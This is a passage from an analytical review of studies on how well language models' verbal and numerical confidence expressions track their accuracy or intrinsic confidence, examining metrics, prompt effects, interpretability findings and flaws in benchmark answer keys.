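If a model is overconfident on nearly everything, almost any method that lowers its stated confidence will reduce its ECE. The method helps a user decide which answers to check only if it lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Xiong and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce ECE considerably, but that telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

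The four-guess prompt shows the same pattern in Tian and colleagues' tables. For GPT-4 on SciQ, it cut the calibration error from 0.201 to 0.056. But accuracy among the more confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815. On TruthfulQA this average hardly changed, and on TriviaQA it rose a little. Asking for alternatives seems to have lowered GPT-4's stated confidence without making it much more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

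Xiong and colleagues compared methods that use only the model's written output with methods that use its internal probabilities. They report that access to the probabilities helped only a little, with an AUROC of 0.605 instead of 0.522 in one comparison, and both values are close to chance. On some tasks there may be no right form of question, because even the model's probabilities barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues got more encouraging results, but mostly from base models and with more favourable formats.

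Small changes in the request can have large effects, in directions that are hard to predict. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its SciQ answer and probability together, the error was 0.234, but it was 0.340 when they asked for the probability in a second message. Having the model reason step by step didn't noticeably improve its calibration in their tests. The form of the question matters, as supporters of the argument claim, but a good result may therefore be specific to one prompt, and a user who sees "90%" can't tell whether it came from a prompt that works.

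### Whether words and numbers share a mechanism

If a model's phrases and numbers came from the same internal estimate, a good result for one would be a reason to expect a good result for the other. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for a shared estimate in Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

The study used 450 short stories in which logic alone determines how sure a reader can be. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case. If the story rules out white and black, the stamp *is* in the yellow case. If it rules out only black, the stamp *might* be in the yellow case. The facts settled the answer in 150 of the stories and left it open in the other 300. This design avoids a problem with factual questions, which is that nobody knows in advance how much a particular model should doubt its answer.

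The model responded to each story in three formats. To test words, the researchers started the sentence for it ("The stamp") so that it had to go on with "is", "might" or something similar. To test abstention, they told it to answer "I don't know" if the facts didn't settle the question. To test numbers, they asked for a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), and counted only a 5 as certain. The model nearly always expressed certainty when it should have, and these were its results on the stories that called for doubt:

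| Format | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| Words such as "is" or "might" | 14% |
| Answering or saying "I don't know" | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The 14% leaves out 61 of the 300 answers, in which the model listed all the possible places or repeated the facts. It used a word such as "might" correctly in 206 of the 300 stories (69%). The model still did much better with words than with numbers, whereas Tian and colleagues had found the two about equal.

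Part of this gap may come from the prompt for scores. It asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", but the researchers had already started the reply with "Confidence:", so the model had to give a score before giving an answer. This makes it unclear what the score refers to. A person who saw that the facts left the question open might reasonably choose a 5, meaning "I'm certain that one can't tell". The 80% is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 14%, where the model made a definite claim that the story didn't support.

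The researchers used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate parts of a model while breaking its computation into many separate "features". Each feature becomes active for a certain kind of content, such as words for possibility. The researchers searched for features that were more active in one kind of story than in the other and that also pushed the model towards "is" or "might".

The researchers found that the push towards "might" came largely from a small group of specialized features, while the push towards "is" came from a broad set of features active in both kinds of story. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that doubt has to override it. When the specialized features are too weakly active, the model writes "is" even though the facts don't justify it.

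Two interventions support this account. When the researchers switched off the 20 most important doubt features in stories where the model had correctly expressed doubt, the share of correct answers fell from 99% to zero. Switching off the 20 most important certainty features in the other stories had no effect. The researchers also amplified the doubt features in 34 cases where the model had wrongly written "is". At two and a half times the features' normal strength, 32 of the 34 answers changed to an expression of doubt.

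The researchers then amplified the same 20 features, at three times their normal strength, in the errors from all the formats:

| Format | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words (at 2.5 times and above) | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Mazzaccara and colleagues write in their abstract that the features generalize across all three ways of expressing uncertainty. This is partly right for "I don't know". The researchers found the features by studying "might" and "could", but the features also corrected more than a third of the "I don't know" errors, so they can't just be triggers for those two words. They also corrected some errors in Chinese and Italian versions of the stories. For scores, one correction in 241 is too few to support the claim.

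The researchers point out that the model put an average probability of 95% on the score 5 in these errors, so a moderate push may have been too weak to change it. That is possible, and the average score did move slightly in the expected direction, but the result would look much the same if scores depended mainly on other features. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to find the features that produce low scores and check whether they overlap with the 20 features for words. The study is evidence that hedging and abstaining partly share a mechanism in one small model that didn't reason before answering. It gives little evidence that numerical scores share that mechanism too.

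*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, January 2026) also suggests that models treat verbal and numerical expressions of confidence differently, though it tested phrases that models read rather than phrases they choose. The study measured how probable various models found true and false versions of the same statement, then inserted expressions of confidence into the statements. Adding "possibly" brought the models' probabilities closer to their accuracy more consistently than adding phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that". The paper suggests that numerical phrases are rarer in training text, so models may have had less chance to learn what they mean. Words didn't always have the expected effect either, as adding "certainly" reduced overconfidence in two of the models.

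### When a result on numbers is evidence about phrases

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives its confidence as 70% each time, and gets 70 right. Its numbers are perfectly calibrated. But suppose that when asked for words instead, it writes "I'm certain" every time. Then 30% of its confident answers are wrong. We can't infer how reliable a model's phrases are from its numbers unless we know how the two are related in that model.

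The most direct check is to get a phrase and a number for the same answer and see whether they rise and fall together across questions. A model could have similar ECEs in both formats and still be overconfident about different questions, so comparing overall scores isn't enough. Asking for a number could also change the model's answer, and then the number wouldn't describe the answer that came with the phrase. Tian and colleagues asked the same questions in both formats, but they used separate prompts and reported only overall scores.

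The phrases then need numerical meanings, which have to come from readers. A survey like the one Tian and colleagues used can supply these, though only roughly, because it averages over people who may disagree about what "likely" means. The model's past accuracy is not a suitable source, because using it would adjust each phrase's meaning to fit the model's mistakes.

Finally, the model must choose its confidence phrase under the same conditions that the conclusion covers. In Tian and colleagues' test, every answer came with a phrase from a list, in a separate field. In ordinary use there is no list, and the models in the 2023 experiment rarely included a phrase when nobody asked for one.

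## The argument that phrases only need a consistent meaning for the model

A model might write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly". If its "perhaps" answers were right 90% of the time on every kind of question, users could still judge its accuracy from the word once they learned what it stood for.

On this view, the 47% error rate from 2023 isn't a fault in itself. If answers with "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time on every subject, a reader could take the phrase to mean "slightly more likely than not" and not be misled. The phrase would be useless if its accuracy were 90% on one task and 40% on another, because readers couldn't learn what it meant.

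*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) both make this argument and then test it. Both point out that people interpret confidence phrases differently, so a model's phrases aren't worthless just because they don't match human usage. If the model used each phrase consistently, someone could work out what it meant and translate it.

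Besides having a consistent meaning, the phrases have to correspond to different levels of accuracy. If "certainly", "probably" and "perhaps" all went with 70% accuracy on every task, their meanings would be consistent, but they wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

The two studies also differ in what they take a phrase to stand for. Liu and colleagues use accuracy, while Liu and Cohan use intrinsic confidence, which, unlike accuracy, can be measured without an answer key.

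### Estimating intrinsic confidence from repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, collected 20 extra answers to each question and had a language model judge which of them contradicted the original answer. Intrinsic confidence in an answer $A$ is then one minus the share of contradictions:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{repeated answers that contradict } A}{\text{all repeated answers}}$$

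Suppose a model first answers "It's Dodoma". Of 20 repeated answers, 13 name Dodoma, six name Dar es Salaam, and one gives only "a city in the interior". The vague answer doesn't contradict Dodoma, so there are six contradictions and the confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. If the first answer had been "It's Dar es Salaam", the vague answer would have contradicted it too, because Dar es Salaam is on the coast. That would have made 14 contradictions and a confidence of 0.30. Hedges in the repeated answers are ignored, so "I think it's Dodoma" counts the same as "Dodoma".

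This method measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, not whether the answer is right. If a model asked for the capital of Tanzania names Dar es Salaam 20 times out of 20, its intrinsic confidence is 1. "I'm certain it's Dar es Salaam" would then accurately report the model's confidence, even though the capital is Dodoma.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept this consequence and call such errors "honest mistakes". They propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, because models can't reliably distinguish their true answers from their false ones. In the studies they review, confidence signals separate right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71, lowering the error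 rate from 25% to 5% by refusing doubtful questions meant giving up 52% of the right answers. They argue that matching words to intrinsic confidence is more feasible because it only requires information already inside the model.

A user, however, mainly wants to know whether the answer is right, and how consistently a model gives the same answer is only sometimes a good guide to that. In Tian and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, consistency was a good guide on trivia but a poor one on questions that invite common misconceptions. On those questions, even wording that perfectly reflected the model's consistency would have warned users poorly.

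### Scoring phrases by how people read them

The early work on faithful calibration did not allow models a private vocabulary. Yona and colleagues gave each answer a decisiveness score, which is the probability that a reader would give to the answer being true, judging only by its wording. An answer's faithfulness is one minus the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

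For the model with a confidence of 0.70 in Dodoma, and with invented but plausible decisiveness scores, the formula gives:

| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Dodoma." | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "It's probably Dodoma." | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Dodoma." | 0.4 | 0.70 |

If a model is sure of most of its answers, it can get a high average faithfulness score by always sounding certain. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and gave each bin equal weight. They call the resulting score cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its intrinsic confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the ten bins.

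The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, which newer models have since replaced. The questions came from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, and Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models expressed no doubt and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, and the same instruction with worked examples raised GPT-4's to 0.63. Most other scores stayed close to 0.5. Even in two of the best-scoring cases, the hedges were only weakly related to intrinsic confidence.

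In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets, including maths, science and common-sense questions. They changed the estimate of intrinsic confidence slightly, counting a repeated answer that neither supports nor contradicts the original as half a contradiction. This lowers the confidence in the Dodoma example from 0.70 to 0.675. They also changed how decisiveness is scored. On 300 short answers with hedges, their scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 study's method, so the older results are not accurate to the two decimal places reported.

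When the models were not asked to express doubt, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple requests for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the request made little consistent difference. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy made faithfulness much worse, which is some evidence that improving faithfulness and matching confidence to accuracy need different methods.

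The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions, which told a model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of language for expressing it. The instructions go in front of the conversation, so the method needs no training. They improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and the largest gain in a model's average cMFG, compared with making no request, was 0.30. In a human evaluation, the new answers won 83% of comparisons with answers to a simple request.

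To find out which part of the instructions mattered, the team removed the description of self-awareness and kept the examples of hedging. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA, with a range where instructions from the two writers gave different results:

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedging only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
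| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

*MetaFaith* describes the appeal to self-awareness as crucial. The appeal did help, but the examples of hedging alone account for half to about three-quarters of the gain.

A model can also get a high cMFG score by hedging every answer equally, which has no value to a user. If a model words every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, as in "it could well be Dodoma", and its answers fill all ten bins, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75. This is as high as any score in the table, although a user can't tell from the wording which answers are doubtful. An increase from 0.5 to 0.75 could therefore mean that a model has learned to hedge the doubtful answers, or that it now hedges nearly all of them. Yona, Geva and Matias themselves warn that uniform hedging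 carries no signal.

Very low scores are also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored 0.00 on a test of hallucination detection when they weren't asked to express doubt. An answer with a confidence of 0.5 can't have a faithfulness below 0.5, whatever its wording, so a score of zero is only possible if no answers fell in the middle confidence bins. On such a dataset, a model that always sounds certain no longer scores 0.5, so a score below 0.5 doesn't have its usual meaning.

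Both studies score wording by how a reader would interpret it, so a model that always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.9 would score badly, even though its usage was consistent.

### The accuracy of answers with each phrase

Liu and colleagues tested whether models use phrases consistently in this way. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, maths, medicine and law. They told each model to answer first and then "incorporate only one epistemic marker to reflect your confidence level".

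Each dataset had two parts. On the first part, the researchers measured how often answers with each phrase were right and took that accuracy as the phrase's meaning, as Tian and colleagues had done in one of their tests. They then calculated the ECE on the second part of the same dataset and on the other datasets. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

| Source of the confidence | Average ECE |
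|---|---|
| Phrase, with its meaning taken from the same dataset | 8.17% |
| Phrase, with its meaning taken from another dataset | 17.73% |
| Number stated by the model | 16.60% |

On a familiar dataset, the translated phrases were about twice as well calibrated as the numbers. On other datasets, the phrases did worse than the numbers for six of the seven models. GPT-4o's numbers were slightly better than its phrases even on the familiar dataset (7.56% against 8.55%).

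The comparison favours the phrases because the researchers used an answer key to assign meanings to the phrases but took the numbers at face value. They could have used the same key to correct the numbers.

A low ECE within one dataset is also easy to achieve. Even phrases chosen at random would get one, because each would have roughly the model's overall accuracy on both parts of the dataset. The 8.17% ECE shows that the phrases' accuracy carries over to similar questions, but other measures are needed to tell whether the phrases differ in accuracy.

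One of these is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a phrase is right 60% of the time on one dataset, 80% on a second and 100% on a third, the mean is 80%, the standard deviation is about 16 points, and the coefficient is 0.20. Liu and colleagues calculated it in two ways:

- For the same phrase on different datasets, the average coefficient was 0.23. A low value would mean that the phrase has a stable meaning.
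- For different phrases on the same dataset, it was 0.20. Here a high value is better, because it means that the phrases stand for different levels of accuracy.

A phrase's accuracy therefore depended at least as much on the dataset as on the phrase. The contrast was greater among phrases used at least 100 times, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.12. Some of the apparent difference between phrases was probably due to chance in small samples.

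Part of the variation across datasets arises because blind guesses are right more often on some datasets than on others. Three of the datasets had yes/no questions, on which a blind guess is right half the time, and the others had several options. If a model wrote "I'm guessing" after every blind guess and never otherwise, those answers would be right 50% of the time on yes/no questions and 25% of the time on questions with four options, even though the phrase always meant the same thing. The researchers also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a phrase with an accuracy below 10%. That is too strict, because a model would have to do much worse than guessing to get an accuracy that low.

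Even if the exact percentages change from task to task, the order of the phrases might stay the same. For example, answers marked "highly likely" might always be correct more often than answers marked "possibly". To test this, the researchers ranked the phrases by accuracy on each dataset and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two datasets have the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

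The average correlation was 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. If answers with "highly likely" are correct more often than answers with "possibly" on medical questions, that is only weak evidence that the same will hold on legal ones. Small samples don't seem to be the main reason for the low correlation. For a phrase with ten uses, the minimum the researchers accepted, they estimated the uncertainty in its accuracy at about 23 percentage points. But when they required at least 100 uses, the average correlation was still 0.21.

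Liu and colleagues blame mixed subject matter and differences in difficulty. The evidence on subject matter is fairly good. Within a dataset, the average ECE was 14% to 16% for two sets that mix many subjects, but only 6% to 10% for the maths, medicine and law sets. The evidence on difficulty is weaker. For two models, the team found correlations of 0.38 and 0.26 between rankings on an easy and a hard set of maths problems. They describe these as low, but both are well above the same models' averages in the main test (0.12 and 0.11). Changing the subject or the format may therefore disturb the rankings more than making the questions harder does.

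### The intrinsic confidence behind each phrase

A defender of the model-centred view could object that accuracy is the wrong test, because it depends on facts the model may not know. The model might always use "probably" at the same level of intrinsic confidence, with only the share of right answers changing. Liu and Cohan tested this on 11 datasets with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

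They estimated intrinsic confidence from repeated answers, as in *MetaFaith*, and averaged it over all sentences in which a model used a given phrase. They then measured how far the intrinsic confidence of new sentences with the same phrase was from this average. For example, if "likely" averaged 0.80 and a new sentence with "likely" had a confidence of 0.60, the error was 0.20.

This measure is stricter than ECE because opposite errors don't cancel out. If half of the "likely" sentences had a confidence of 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average of 0.80 would be correct for the group but 0.20 off for every sentence. The errors therefore can't be compared with the percentages from the other study.

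The results for five of the models show the main patterns:

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Variation of one phrase across datasets | Variation among phrases in one dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
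| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

All 13 models had larger errors on other datasets than on the same one, and GPT-5's error more than doubled. In 12 of the 13, a phrase's meaning varied more between datasets than the meanings of different phrases varied within a dataset. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern with accuracy. For several models, including GPT-5, the confidence behind a phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" partly reflects how easy the whole task is.

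In the table, the two Gemini 3 models have the smallest errors on other datasets, apart from a tie with Qwen3-32B, but this is less impressive than it looks because their phrases hardly differ in average confidence. If every phrase goes with an average confidence of about 0.9, an estimate of 0.9 will usually be close, whichever phrase the model chose.

The models' phrases clustered together, although their intrinsic confidence within a dataset generally ranged from 0 to 1. The models gave some answers consistently and contradicted themselves on others, but their wording mostly didn't reflect the difference. This is the strongest evidence against the model-centred view, because it doesn't depend on how people interpret the phrases or on whether the answers were right.

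When Liu and Cohan plotted each phrase's average confidence, the larger models' phrases still formed several separate clusters within the narrow range. These models seem to have a few coarse levels of doubt, with many interchangeable phrases at each level.

Liu and Cohan also tried a self-awareness instruction like those in *MetaFaith* on four models. The variation among phrases fell in all four, for instance from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B. One would expect this pattern if some of *MetaFaith*'s gains came from more uniform hedging, but the phrases' averages could also move closer together for other reasons.

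### Why the two studies disagree about ranking

Liu and Cohan's main results on the order of the phrases look much better than those of the earlier study by Liu and colleagues. Eleven of Liu and Cohan's 13 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68, while the average in the earlier study was 0.21.

Much of this difference comes from answers without a hedge. Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own and ranked it with the others. When they removed it, most of the correlations fell sharply:

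| Model | With unhedged answers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A single stable item can have a large effect on a rank correlation. If two datasets share five items, and one always ranks first while the other four are in random order, the expected correlation is 0.5. With three items, it is 0.75. Most of these models evidently distinguish between hedging and not hedging, but distinguish much less between one hedge and another.

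Liu and colleagues also put answers without a marker in a separate group, so that grouping alone can't explain the difference. But a missing marker meant different things under the two prompts. Liu and Cohan told the models to use a marker when uncertain, so a model that followed the instruction left it out when it was sure. Liu and colleagues asked for a marker in every answer, so an answer without one was mainly a failure to follow the instruction, and there was no particular reason for it to rank near the top.

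Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough comparison. The model's rank correlation was 0.11 in the first study and 0.46 in the second, but the second figure fell to 0.18 when Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged answers. Without those answers, the two studies nearly agree, at least for this model.

For the other models, some of the difference remains, and several other features of the studies may contribute to it:

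- Accuracy is a noisier measure than intrinsic confidence. Each answer is either right or wrong, while repeated answers give a value anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average for a phrase usually settles down after fewer uses.
- Liu and Cohan averaged their correlations with a method that gives high values more weight. It turns correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 into an average of 0.66, where the ordinary average would be 0.50.
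- The second study had newer models. In the first, the more accurate models tended to have more stable rankings.

An opposite effect may have lowered some of the figures that exclude unhedged answers. Liu and Cohan count only expressions of caution or doubt as markers, while the first study also included phrases such as "fairly certain". A ranking of hedges alone covers a narrower range of confidence, so small errors can easily change the order of phrases that are close together.

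Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models in the study, kept its hedges in a very stable order across tasks. This shows that such consistency is possible, but the result is hard to explain, since the larger Qwen models didn't keep a consistent order.

### Using phrases on one fixed task

Both studies found that phrases keep their meaning much better within a dataset than across datasets. A company that uses one model for one kind of question, such as whether a claim meets the same insurance rules, could therefore measure what each phrase means for that kind of question. It would collect the model's answers to questions with known solutions and count how often the answers using each phrase are right.

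Suppose the company checks 1,000 answers and gets these results:

| Wording | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 600 | 540 (90%) | 60 |
| "Likely" | 300 | 210 (70%) | 90 |
| "Possibly" | 100 | 55 (55%) | 45 |

If employees then review only the hedged answers, they look at 40% of the answers and can expect to see 69% of the errors (135 of every 195). A random selection of the same size would contain about 40% of the errors. This works even if "possibly" doesn't mean 55% in other settings or to most people.

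The method only works if the phrases have clearly different error rates, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. It also needs enough checked answers for each phrase. Liu and colleagues put the uncertainty in a phrase's accuracy at about 23 percentage points for 10 uses, 10 points for 50 and 5 points for 200. Since models use many phrases and most of them probably differ little, combining the rare ones would be sensible. Simply dividing answers into hedged and unhedged may be best, because that distinction held up best in Liu and Cohan's rankings.

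Without an answer key, the company could ask the model each question repeatedly and compare its phrases with how much its answers vary. This would take about 20 extra answers per question during the check and none afterwards. But it would only show which phrases go with unstable answers, so the company would miss any error that the model makes consistently.

It should also ask the model for numbers and correct them with the same checked answers, because neither study shows that phrases would do better than corrected numbers. It would have to repeat the check whenever the model, the instructions or the mix of questions changes. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicine and then about tax law can't do any of this, because the questions keep changing and there is no set of checked answers.

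## How far hard questions and prompt wording explain the 47%

The 47% depends on more than the models' choice of phrases. The questions may have been too hard for the models, some of the prompts steered their responses, and the answer key contains mistakes. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each factor mattered.

### How often the models were right overall

The figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that the models were right only about 45% of the time overall. Answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time, 8 points above that rate. Answers with a weakener, such as "I'm not sure", were right 32% of the time, 13 points below it, so weakeners seem to have been more informative than strengtheners.

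The 45% is an estimate from rounded figures that pool nine models and dozens of prompts. Because of rounding alone, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 48%, and the gain from strengtheners could be anywhere from 5 to 12 points.

Refusals add another uncertainty, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how they scored responses that named none of the four options. The phrase "I cannot provide a definitive answer" occurs in about 11% of the answers with weakeners, if each use comes from a different answer. If all of these were refusals and were scored as wrong, leaving them out would raise the accuracy of answers with weakeners from 32% to 36%.

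Some responses may also have named no option because they were cut off. The researchers capped each response at 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, and 24 of the 49 prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model could reach the limit before naming an option. If such answers counted as wrong, the 45% understates the models' knowledge. They could also affect the 47%, because an unfinished answer could easily have "I am confident" near the beginning. Refusals should hardly affect the 47%, because few of them would contain "I am certain".

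### Prompts that asked for only one tone

Of the 48 prompts other than the basic one, eight were requests for expressions of certainty only, and eight for expressions of doubt only. One prompt for doubt was "Using expressions of uncertainty, explain your thought process step by step". A model that follows this instruction will hedge even answers it reliably gets right. A model that follows a request for certainty will sound certain even when it is guessing, so its confident answers will be wrong as often as its answers in general.

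These are the shares of answers with each kind of marker. The last row is a calculation from the other rows and the overall averages, so it's approximate:

| Prompts | Number | Strengthener | Weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 8 | 3% | 3% |
| Certainty or doubt, as the model chooses | 24 | 24% | 15% |
| Only certainty or only doubt, with reasoning | 16 | about 22% | about 18% |

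The third row is the best evidence against the objection. When the prompt offered both options, the models still expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, by 24% to 15%. With an accuracy of about 45%, they should have expressed uncertainty more often. Many of these prompts asked for a "certainty level" or a "degree of certainty", which may have pushed the models towards certainty, but "certainty level: low" would have been an equally natural reply.

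The reply shows that the models leaned towards certainty without being told to. It doesn't show how often their confident answers to those 24 prompts were wrong, because the 47% covers all the prompts together. The table does limit how much the one-sided prompts can have mattered, since they supplied only about three-eighths of all the strengtheners. The error rate for the remaining confident answers depends on how accurate those three-eighths were:

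| If confident answers to one-sided prompts were right | then the other confident answers were wrong |
|---|---|
| 53% of the time, like the rest | 47% of the time |
| 45% of the time, like answers in general | 42% of the time |
| 25% of the time, like blind guesses | 30% of the time |

The middle row uses the most natural assumption, because a model told to sound certain should be about as accurate as usual. On that assumption, the one-sided prompts account for about five of the 47 percentage points. Even in the extreme case in the last row, the remaining error rate is far too high to justify "I'm certain".

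### Counting phrases and pooling models

Neither count includes mid-strength markers such as "I'm fairly confident", which must appear in nearly a third of the answers to the 24 prompts that offered a choice.

Adding the mid-strength answers to the confident group probably wouldn't lower its error rate. To match the overall accuracy, answers with neither a strengthener nor a weakener must also have been right about 45% of the time. If that holds for the mid-strength answers too, including them would raise the error rate from 47% to about 51%. Leaving them out is unfair to the models in a different way, because a wrong answer with "I'm fairly confident" gives the reader a little warning that the counts don't reflect.

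The phrase search also produced some false matches. "I know" is the third most common strengthener, with 2,661 uses, but it also occurs in "as far as I know", which is a hedge. These false matches would have little effect on the result. If they made up a tenth of the answers counted as confident and had average accuracy, the error rate for the truly confident answers would be 46% instead of 47%.

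Pooling the models matters more. An average of 47% could come from three strong models with error rates of 25% and six weak ones with error rates of 58%, and then it wouldn't describe any of them. Pooling can also make phrases look more informative than they are. Imagine two models whose phrases have nothing to do with whether an answer is right:

| | Accuracy, whatever the phrase | Strengtheners per 100 answers | Weakeners per 100 answers |
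|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Smaller model | 30% | 10 | 30 |

In the pooled answers, those with strengtheners are right 52.5% of the time and those with weakeners 37.5%, not far from the published 53% and 32%. Yet someone who used only one of these models would learn nothing from its phrases about whether an answer was right. Pooling could also explain some of the gap in the real data, because the two models that used weakeners more often, LLaMA-2-7B and Claude-Instant, are ones that Zhou and colleagues describe as smaller. "I'm certain" may therefore have meant even less to the user of a single model than the eight-point gain suggests.

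### Errors in the MMLU answer key

A confident answer can also count as wrong because the question or its answer key is faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They found unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no right answer or more than one, and wrong answers in the key. In one formal logic question, the key marks $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as right and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, though the two mean the same thing.

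"Are We Done with MMLU?" found faults in more than 9% of the questions it checked and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The figures differ because the first gives every subject equal weight, while the second gives more weight to subjects with more questions. The first fits the 2023 experiment better, because Zhou and colleagues apparently used MMLU's small development set, which has five questions per subject. If that set is as faulty as the rest, about 26 of the 284 questions had a fault.

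Even if every confident answer to a faulty question counted as wrong, removing those questions would only reduce the error rate from 47% to about 42%. The real effect is probably smaller, since an answer to a faulty question can still match the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suspect the models had memorised the questions.

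Some faults in a question don't excuse a confident answer. One econometrics question asks about "equation 16" but doesn't include it. A model that replies "I'm certain it's (B)" has made a mistake, even if (B) matches the answer key.

The faulty questions are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions had a fault, and GPT-4's score rose from 0.60 to 0.86 when the researchers counted only the sound ones. Virology supplied only about five of the 284 questions, though a test made up mostly of virology questions would have been useless for measuring confidence.

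### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. A simpler explanation than the popular ones, vanity and wishful thinking, is that people judge difficulty imperfectly. When questions get harder, accuracy falls, but confidence falls only to the extent that the person or model detects the added difficulty.

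A model with no bias at all can show the effect. Say it gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, but a quarter of the easy questions seem hard to it and a quarter of the hard ones seem easy. On a test with equal numbers of both, its answers are right 80% of the time when the question seems easy (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%) and 60% of the time when it seems hard. The model states exactly these two numbers, so its calibration on the mixed test is perfect. Then it takes two other tests and behaves in the same way:

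| Test | Average confidence | Accuracy | Error rate of answers given with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Only easy questions | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Only hard questions | 65% | 50% | 50% |

On the hard test, the model is overconfident by 15 points and half of its more confident answers are wrong. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that the model can't judge its own knowledge. The 2023 models got more than half of their questions wrong, so hard questions may have given the same impression of them.

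Some evidence suggests that models do judge difficulty poorly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that language models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Red herrings added to the problems hurt performance most on those the models had rated as easy.

Noise can't explain everything, however. The imaginary model never goes above 80%, because it allows for its judgment being unreliable. A model that did the same in words would write "probably" and hardly ever "absolutely certain", which was the fourth most common strengthener in 2023. If noise were the only cause, overconfidence and underconfidence should also cancel out over a fair mixture of questions. Testing that requires both easy and hard questions.

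### A preregistered study with easy and hard questions

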